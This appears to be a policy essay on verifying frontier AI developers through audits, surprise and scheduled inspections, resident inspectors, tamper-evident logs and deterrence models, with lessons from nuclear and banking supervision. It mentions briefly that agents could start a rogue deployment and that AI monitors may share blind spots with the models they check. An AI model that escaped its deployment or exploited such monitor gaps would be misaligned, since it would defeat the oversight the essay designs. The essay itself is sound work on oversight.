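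Using AI to read evidence adds another way to miss things. Suppose an AI marks 100,000 transcripts as harmless, and a person then reads 100 of them at random and agrees about every one. The inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 100,000 are harmful, but that could still be almost 3,000 transcripts. A better test is to mix in transcripts already known to be harmful. If the AI catches 40 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. That estimate may be too optimistic if the planted transcripts are cruder than real ones, or if the AI is a copy of the model under investigation and shares its blind spots.

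AI evaluators may well be more honest than this comparison implies. METR published the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring, even though Anthropic had invited it in. It has also reported that agents at leading developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which no developer would want to advertise. METR publishes its reports under its own name, so other researchers can criticize them, whereas brands and factories usually keep social audits secret. METR's main asset is also its reputation, which would be badly damaged if a developer it had cleared turned out to have hidden something obvious.

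These publications are good evidence that METR doesn't suppress everything awkward. They are weaker evidence about what it would do with a finding that could block a product launch, or about newer evaluators with commercial ties. A critical report is also stronger evidence than a clean one from the same evaluator, because an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a developer has a reason to leave out problems but no reason to invent them.

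### What "nothing found" should come with

A reader who knows only that inspectors found nothing has to guess the detection probability. If 22% and 80% seem equally likely, a 30% prior that there was something to find falls to 17%. With enough detail to tell which is right, the reader could lower it to 25% if the detection probability was 22%, or to 8% if it was 80%. Charnock and colleagues list a bare statement that a review took place as one disclosure option, but they recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

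An honest report should disclose at least the following:

| Disclosure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which practices the inspectors looked for, and which they didn't | Silence about a building is not evidence that it is sound |
| When the company learned of the visit, and when the inspectors could first see each system | The company may have had time to change settings |
| What they examined, out of how much, over what period, and who chose the sample | A company can leave bad transcripts out of a sample |
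| Any access they asked for and didn't get | The missing evidence may be the most important |
| Who inspected, with what skills, who paid, and any earlier visits or jobs at the company | These affect what inspectors notice and report |
| What AI tools read, and how often they failed in tests | An unreliable reader misses things |
| What the company removed, whether it matters to the conclusions, and whether inspectors raised any findings only privately | Readers can't otherwise tell a clean visit from an edited one |
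| The estimated chance of detecting each practice, and the basis for it | Bayes' rule needs this number |
| When the conclusions expire | A developer can change its systems the next day |

Proposals for AI audits already include some of this. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to say whether any redactions are material. They would let developers redact only sensitive information, not findings that are merely unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level of assurance and the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

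The detection probability is the hardest item to supply, but inspectors could estimate it by testing themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. At an AI developer, a board member could ask one engineer to leave ten harmless test agents without a monitor before an inspection. If the inspectors found seven, their detection probability for that practice would be about 70%, though with only ten agents it could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A company deliberately hiding something will probably do it better than an engineer helping with a test, so the result is closer to an upper limit.

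For the earlier example of a developer that says it monitors all its agents, a useful clean report might include a paragraph like this:

> We looked for agents running without a monitor. The company learned of our visit at 9:00, and we could read its records from 9:15. We matched six months of serving records with monitor scores and found no type of work with coverage below 99%. We did not check agents run by contractors or directly on research chips. We found seven of the ten gaps that a board member had arranged as a test. We don't know how accurate the monitor is. The company removed two sentences about the monitor's design, which do not affect our conclusions. These conclusions apply until the company changes its rules on monitoring.

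This should sound less reassuring than "the inspectors found no violations", because the inspectors had a limited view, though a developer's lawyers might object.

A more serious objection is that the developer can learn from the paragraph where to hide things next time. If inspectors never look at contractors, the developer can move its unmonitored agents to them. But the developer will often know what the inspectors skipped anyway, because its staff saw what they opened. Inspectors can still keep their plans for the next visit secret and vary what they examine. They could also share details that would help a developer evade them with a regulator only, as long as they disclose in the public report that they have done so.

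## Choosing between surprise visits, scheduled reviews and permanent inspectors

An inspectorate could visit an AI developer on random days, on agreed dates or after certain events. It could also station inspectors there permanently. Inspectors would find different things under each option, and how well each one works depends heavily on how long the developer keeps its logs.

### What each option finds

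| Timing | Finds best | Tends to miss | Main cost | Average time since the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, every three months | Problems the company doesn't know about; anything that takes weeks to examine | Settings that the company changes for the review | Weeks of work each time, but easy to plan | 46 days |
| Event-triggered | The causes of an incident; the effects of a major change | Events that the company doesn't report | Staff on standby | Depends on events |
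| Random, four times a year on average | Practices that the company can hide quickly | Anything that takes long study | A few days of work each time, plus accounts kept ready | 91 days |
| Continuous | Changes as they happen; corrections that don't last | Things the inspectors have got used to | Salaries all year | About a day, for whatever the inspectors follow |

Inspectors' latest findings are older on average when visits are random than when they are scheduled at the same average frequency. If reviews take place every 91 days, the last one was on average 46 days ago. If each day instead has a 4 in 365 chance of a visit, the last one was on average 91 days ago, because long gaps between visits take up more of the year than short ones.

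How often inspectors need to check something depends on how fast it changes. A report on who approves releases may still be accurate after six months, but one on monitor settings could be wrong the next day. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases when they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings and model behaviour.

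Event-triggered reviews bring inspectors in when they are needed, provided someone tells them about the event. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large rise in a model's abilities, new tools for agents, a change in monitoring or a serious incident. Most of these are visible only inside the company. Even an honest company can fail to report a trigger it hasn't recognized, as OpenAI's responders would probably have done with the security alert of 27 June. Reviews at the developer's discretion are weaker still, because the developer can invite inspectors when it expects a good result.

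### Three proposals

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. Evaluators who stay don't have to set up access again for each review, they get to know the developer's systems, and they can check whether a correction lasts. Charnock and colleagues see periodic and event-triggered reviews only as a stopgap. They are less supportive of surprise visits, partly because a developer might have to pause or change a large training run to accommodate one, and partly because surprise adds little when evidence is hard to manipulate.

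The point about evidence is right for invoices and checkpoints but much weaker for monitor settings and agent permissions. Continuous assessment also covers these, but only if evaluators can check a setting without first booking a session with the team that owns the system. The access that the chief executives have promised may or may not allow this.

Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff in the highest of their four levels of assurance. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, and they estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two. But the hard parts of the highest level are the hardware checks and cryptographic records, which are meant to withstand an opponent with a government's resources. An inspector with a working account can find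 out whether a monitor is on without them.

The most optimistic proposal is whole-lab inspection, described in AI Frontiers. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could question staff, walk around data centres and use AI agents to search the records. The article argues that this could verify limits on AI development now, including bans on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, and that only political will is missing.

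The article is right that none of this needs new technology. Inspectors who can read everything have many more records to compare, so a false record is harder to maintain. But the article gives no number of inspectors or budget, and it says that spotting forbidden training or research may be "largely trivial". METR needed three weeks for just part of Anthropic's monitoring, which suggests that the work would be harder than that.

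Restrictions on research would be especially hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, which a developer with 50,000 chips would hardly notice. Whole-lab inspectors might still find such work in code or messages, but they would have to understand what they were reading. The article's own precedent, in which American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads, was easier in this respect because warheads are physical objects.

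Scher lists full-time auditors as one of 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, alongside whistleblowers, AI review of code and intelligence gathering, and warns that some aren't ready. Treating auditors as one method among many seems a better estimate of what inspectors can do alone. Whole-lab inspection is most convincing for large training runs, which need many chips and people.

### How often a visit would overlap with a two-week practice

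Suppose a developer runs its hacking tests without a monitor for 14 days. If inspectors make *n* one-day visits on random days of the year, and the practice leaves readable logs for *R* days after it ends, the chance that at least one visit falls while there is something to see is

1 − (1 − (14 + *R*)/365)ⁿ.

| Visits a year | No logs | Logs kept 30 days | Logs kept 90 days | Logs kept 180 days |
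|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| 4 | 14% | 40% | 74% | 95% |
| 12 | 37% | 79% | 98% | Over 99% |

Increasing the number of visits from four to twelve raises the chance of detection from 14% to 37% but triples the cost. Keeping logs for 30 days while staying at four visits gives a slightly higher chance than twelve visits, and keeping them for 90 days gives twice the chance.

With 90 days of logs, scheduled reviews detect more than random visits. If reviews take place every 91 days, a 14-day practice will always have left something in the logs by the next review, so the chance of detecting it is 100%, compared with 74% for random visits. This is true even if the company starts the practice the day after a review. Without logs, scheduled reviews would never catch a practice timed that way.

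These chances of overlap are higher than the chances of detection. If inspectors notice the practice half the time when there is something to see, and each visit is independent, four random visits would have a 7% chance of detecting it without logs and a 46% chance with 90 days of logs.

This assumes that the logs are accurate. If the developer can edit them, a scheduled review gives it three months to do so. Logs can therefore matter more than surprise if they are protected from editing, but otherwise they may not.

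### Protecting the logs

As a simple protection against tampering, the developer can send the inspectorate a checksum of each day's logs every night, without sharing the logs themselves. If somebody changes an entry in March and inspectors open the file in May, its checksum will no longer match the one they received. The developer could still delete the whole file, but it would then have to explain why the file was missing.

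Long retention shouldn't cost much if the developer stores transcripts separately from the basic facts about each agent session, such as the time, account, model, permissions and monitor's score. At one kilobyte per session, the basic facts for two million sessions would take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Transcripts are much larger and more sensitive, so there is good reason to delete them sooner.

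A checksum can't reveal activity that was never logged, such as an agent run directly on research chips, bypassing the serving system. Surprise visits are still useful here because inspectors can see which programs are running when they arrive and check whether each one appears in the logs. They can also start a harmless agent of their own and look for its entry an hour later. A few such checks a year make the rest of the logs easier to trust.

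### When the threat of a visit is enough

A visit that finds nothing may still have been worthwhile if the prospect of it kept the developer honest. A simple game shows how often inspectors would have to come. Treat each two-week period as one round, in which the company either complies or switches off a monitor to save time. Switching it off is worth 1 to the company, and getting caught costs it 20. A visit costs the inspectorate 1, and catches a violation half the time. A violation that nobody catches costs the inspectorate 10, because it cares about the harm. (All the numbers are invented.)

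| | Inspectors visit | Inspectors stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 0, inspectorate −1 | Company 0, inspectorate 0 |
| Company violates | Company −9, inspectorate −6 | Company 1, inspectorate −10 |

If the company always complied, the inspectors would stop coming, and then the company would do better by violating. The game is in equilibrium only when both sides are unpredictable, with the inspectors visiting in 10% of periods and the company violating in 20%.

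Doubling the company's loss from getting caught doesn't reduce violations in this game. The inspectors can then keep the company indifferent between complying and violating by visiting in only 5% of periods, and it still violates in 20%. Inspectors do better if they can commit to a visit rate. If a law requires them to visit in slightly more than 10% of periods, however trustworthy the company seems, complying is always better for the company. Four random visits a year are enough, since they give a 14% chance of a visit in any two weeks.

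The required frequency of visits depends heavily on how much a company loses if it is caught. If it loses only 5, inspectors need a 40% chance of a visit in each period, and even twelve visits a year fall just short. Keeping logs for 90 days would solve the problem, because four visits a year would then reach 74% of violations.

Deterrence has limits that the game leaves out. It can't prevent a failure that the company doesn't know about. It may also do little to stop an engineer from switching off a monitor to meet a deadline, since she gets the benefit and the company bears most of the loss.

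A right to inspect may also deter less if using it amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. This may be because it deters everyone or because governments are reluctant to accuse each other. An AI inspectorate could avoid the problem by letting a computer choose the dates, so that a visit wouldn't imply suspicion.

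### When to announce a check

If inspectors are too few for random visits to deter anyone, it can be better to announce where they will be. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, showed this with the example of police on a road. Suppose they can watch 10 miles out of 100, and speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver. (These numbers are invented too.)

- With a fine of $300 and the police in secret places, a driver who speeds can expect to pay $30 a mile, so nobody speeds anywhere.
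- With a fine of $100, the expected cost is only $10 a mile, so everybody speeds everywhere. If the police announce which 10 miles they are watching, drivers will at least slow down there.

Lazear mainly had school tests in mind, where announcing the 10 miles corresponds to telling students exactly what the test will cover. That works best for students who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

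Suppose inspectors can thoroughly check two of a developer's ten riskiest practices each quarter. With the numbers from the game, a developer that would lose 20 if caught should comply on all ten as long as it doesn't know which two they will choose. Each violation gains it 1 but has a 10% chance of discovery, for an expected loss of 2. With a loss of only 5 if caught, the expected loss is 0.5, and the developer would violate on all ten. The inspectors should then announce the two most dangerous practices and always check those. For example, they might say that one of them will attend every hacking test.

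Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, later modelled a regulator who wants to learn how good a firm is and also to give it a reason to stay good. Scheduled reviews are best if learning matters most, because the regulator gains little from looking again just after an inspection. If incentives matter most, random inspections with a constant chance each day are best, because the firm never has a safe period. If both matter, their model suggests a mixture in which each firm gets a break after an inspection. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times.

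A break from inspections after each visit would be risky at an AI developer, which could run agents unmonitored for those few weeks. But inspections in the model of Varas and colleagues reveal only the firm's current quality. If inspectors can also read last month's logs, they can detect misconduct that took place just after a visit, and the case for random timing is weaker. It seems reasonable to schedule the slow reviews and keep a constant chance of a short surprise visit, without the break.

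An experiment in Chile supports random timing but raises a concern about the frequency of inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular but overfished species, every September. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the fisheries authority to vary how often and how predictably inspectors visited street markets. They then sent trained surveyors posing as customers to find out whether vendors would still sell hake.

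Many vendors hid illegal fish sales from inspectors. Some kept the fish out of sight, and others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, when selling it was legal. Predictable visits weren't effective, but infrequent random visits reduced illegal sales a lot. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster and got better at cheating.

Twelve visits a year to an AI developer might therefore achieve less than calculated, especially if the inspectors open the same systems in the same order each time. The experiment also shows the value of a measurement that doesn't depend on the inspectors, since Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak could not have detected the hidden fish from inspection records alone. The harmless agents that inspectors run to test a developer's logs are roughly equivalent to the mystery shoppers.

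### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant. They watch daily operations, and specialists visit for inspections that need other skills. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, permanently stations examiners at those with more than $500 billion in assets.

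Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem for years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurized water. GAO concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognized what they meant. A surprise visit would have made no difference, because the inspectors were already on site and had the evidence.

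Bank examiners have also failed to act on warnings. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the OCC. But other reports the OCC received showed that the unit responsible was repeatedly breaking its own risk limits, and the examiners hadn't followed up. At Wells Fargo, staff opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. Examiners had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices by 2010, years before the scandal became public, and the OCC's own review found that it had missed chances to act.

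Some of this may be capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook or interests of the company they inspect. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described its supervisors as too deferential to banks. One person interviewed for the report saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Inspectors who have long been familiar with a site can find less, even without capture. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee ruled out capture and attributed the difference to restaurants learning what each inspector cared about and to inspectors paying more attention on their first visit.

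Inspectors need longer to learn an AI developer's systems than a kitchen, so replacing residents often is not a sufficient remedy. The NRC lets its residents stay at one plant for up to seven years. That seems too long at a company whose systems may be unrecognizable after two, because a resident's knowledge goes out of date while their friendships with staff remain. Charnock et al. suggest that the residents' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings. Outsiders could also do some inspections themselves and notice things the residents have stopped seeing.

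*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the evaluators Anthropic has promised to host would have a desk and a right to publish but would lack three things that bank supervisors have. Supervisors don't depend on the bank for money, they have a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and they can stop the bank from doing something.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its funding from the companies it regulates. The fees are compulsory, which protects the agencies because a bank can't stop paying after a critical report. This protection failed when banks could change supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished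 that office after the financial crisis.

The other two differences are important, but a power to act is useful only if supervisors are willing to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. They had seen many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them in time.

These failures suggest that permanent access mostly solves the problem of getting in, but that inspectors can still fail to recognize what they see or to act on it. The failures don't show how many problems resident inspectors prevented, and a reactor or bank without them might well have done worse.

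### A combined design for one developer

The following design is illustrative. It assumes a single large developer, a legal right of access and an inspectorate funded by a compulsory fee.

| Part | Staff and frequency | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Four, all year | 880 |
| Scheduled reviews | Every three months; two outside specialists join the residents for ten days | 80 |
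| Surprise visits | Four a year on average; two outside inspectors, with one day on site and one to write up | 16 |
| Event-triggered reviews | About six a year; two outside specialists for five days | 60 |
| Back-checks | After each scheduled review; two other inspectors for two days | 16 |
| **Total** | | **1,052** |

At $2,500 a person-day, the staff would cost about $2.6 million a year. Using AI models to read transcripts would add $1 million, bringing the total to $3.6 million, in line with the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues expect for their top two levels. The surprise visits take up less than 2% of the staff time, so leaving them out would save little.

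One of the four residents would follow how agents are monitored and what permissions they have, another would follow training runs and chip use, and a third would follow model testing. The fourth would handle incidents, interviews and the company's public promises. Each would stay for two years, with one leaving every six months so that three always know the systems. They couldn't work for the developer for a year after leaving.

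The residents would also briefly check the ten most important settings, such as whether a monitor covers the hacking tests. If they picked one of the ten at random each working day, they would have a 35% chance of missing any particular setting for two weeks. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that if an employer rechecks the backgrounds of a random 10% of its staff each year, about 349 out of 1,000 employees will not have been rechecked after ten years.

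The residents could reduce these gaps by shuffling the ten settings every two weeks and checking one a day in that order. But the company might notice that a setting was unlikely to be checked again soon after a check, so each day the residents would also check a second setting, drawn at random from all ten. Together, the two checks would reach a given setting in about 94% of two-week periods.

Every morning, including weekends, a computer at the inspectorate would make a random draw with a 1.1% chance of sending the outside team. The resident inspectors wouldn't know the date in advance either, so they couldn't reveal it by accident. There is a 2% chance that a year would pass without a visit, which is tolerable because the scheduled reviews would happen anyway. The outside team would focus on whatever is easiest to change and on whether the logs match what is running.

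The log rules would be:

- The developer keeps the basic facts about every agent session, and the history of monitor settings and permissions, for two years.
- It keeps full transcripts for 180 days, or two years if they relate to an alert or an incident.
- It sends the inspectorate checksums of all these records every night.
- Nobody deletes a record early without a resident's written agreement.
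- Contractors that test the developer's models follow the same rules.

If transcripts are kept for 180 days, even a practice that lasts 14 days would be on record for at least two scheduled reviews, so the second team could catch what the first missed. Scheduled reviews would also be the best time to discuss corrections, since factories seem to improve slightly more after announced audits than after unannounced ones.

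If resident inspectors found something wrong, they would put a question in writing, and the company would have two working days to answer. If it hadn't corrected a serious problem within two weeks, the inspectors would have to tell its board and the regulator, which could order the company to stop the work. Making the report to the regulator automatic would leave less room for the hesitation seen at banks. In a few cases agreed beforehand, such as a hacking test with an open internet connection and no monitor, the inspectors could stop the work themselves for 48 hours.

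An inspectorate that couldn't afford permanent inspectors should keep the log rules, the scheduled reviews and the surprise visits. With four specialists at each review instead of two, this would take 176 person-days and cost about $440,000 a year, plus the cost of AI models. The inspectors would learn of most changes up to three months late and would spend part of each review learning how the systems now worked.
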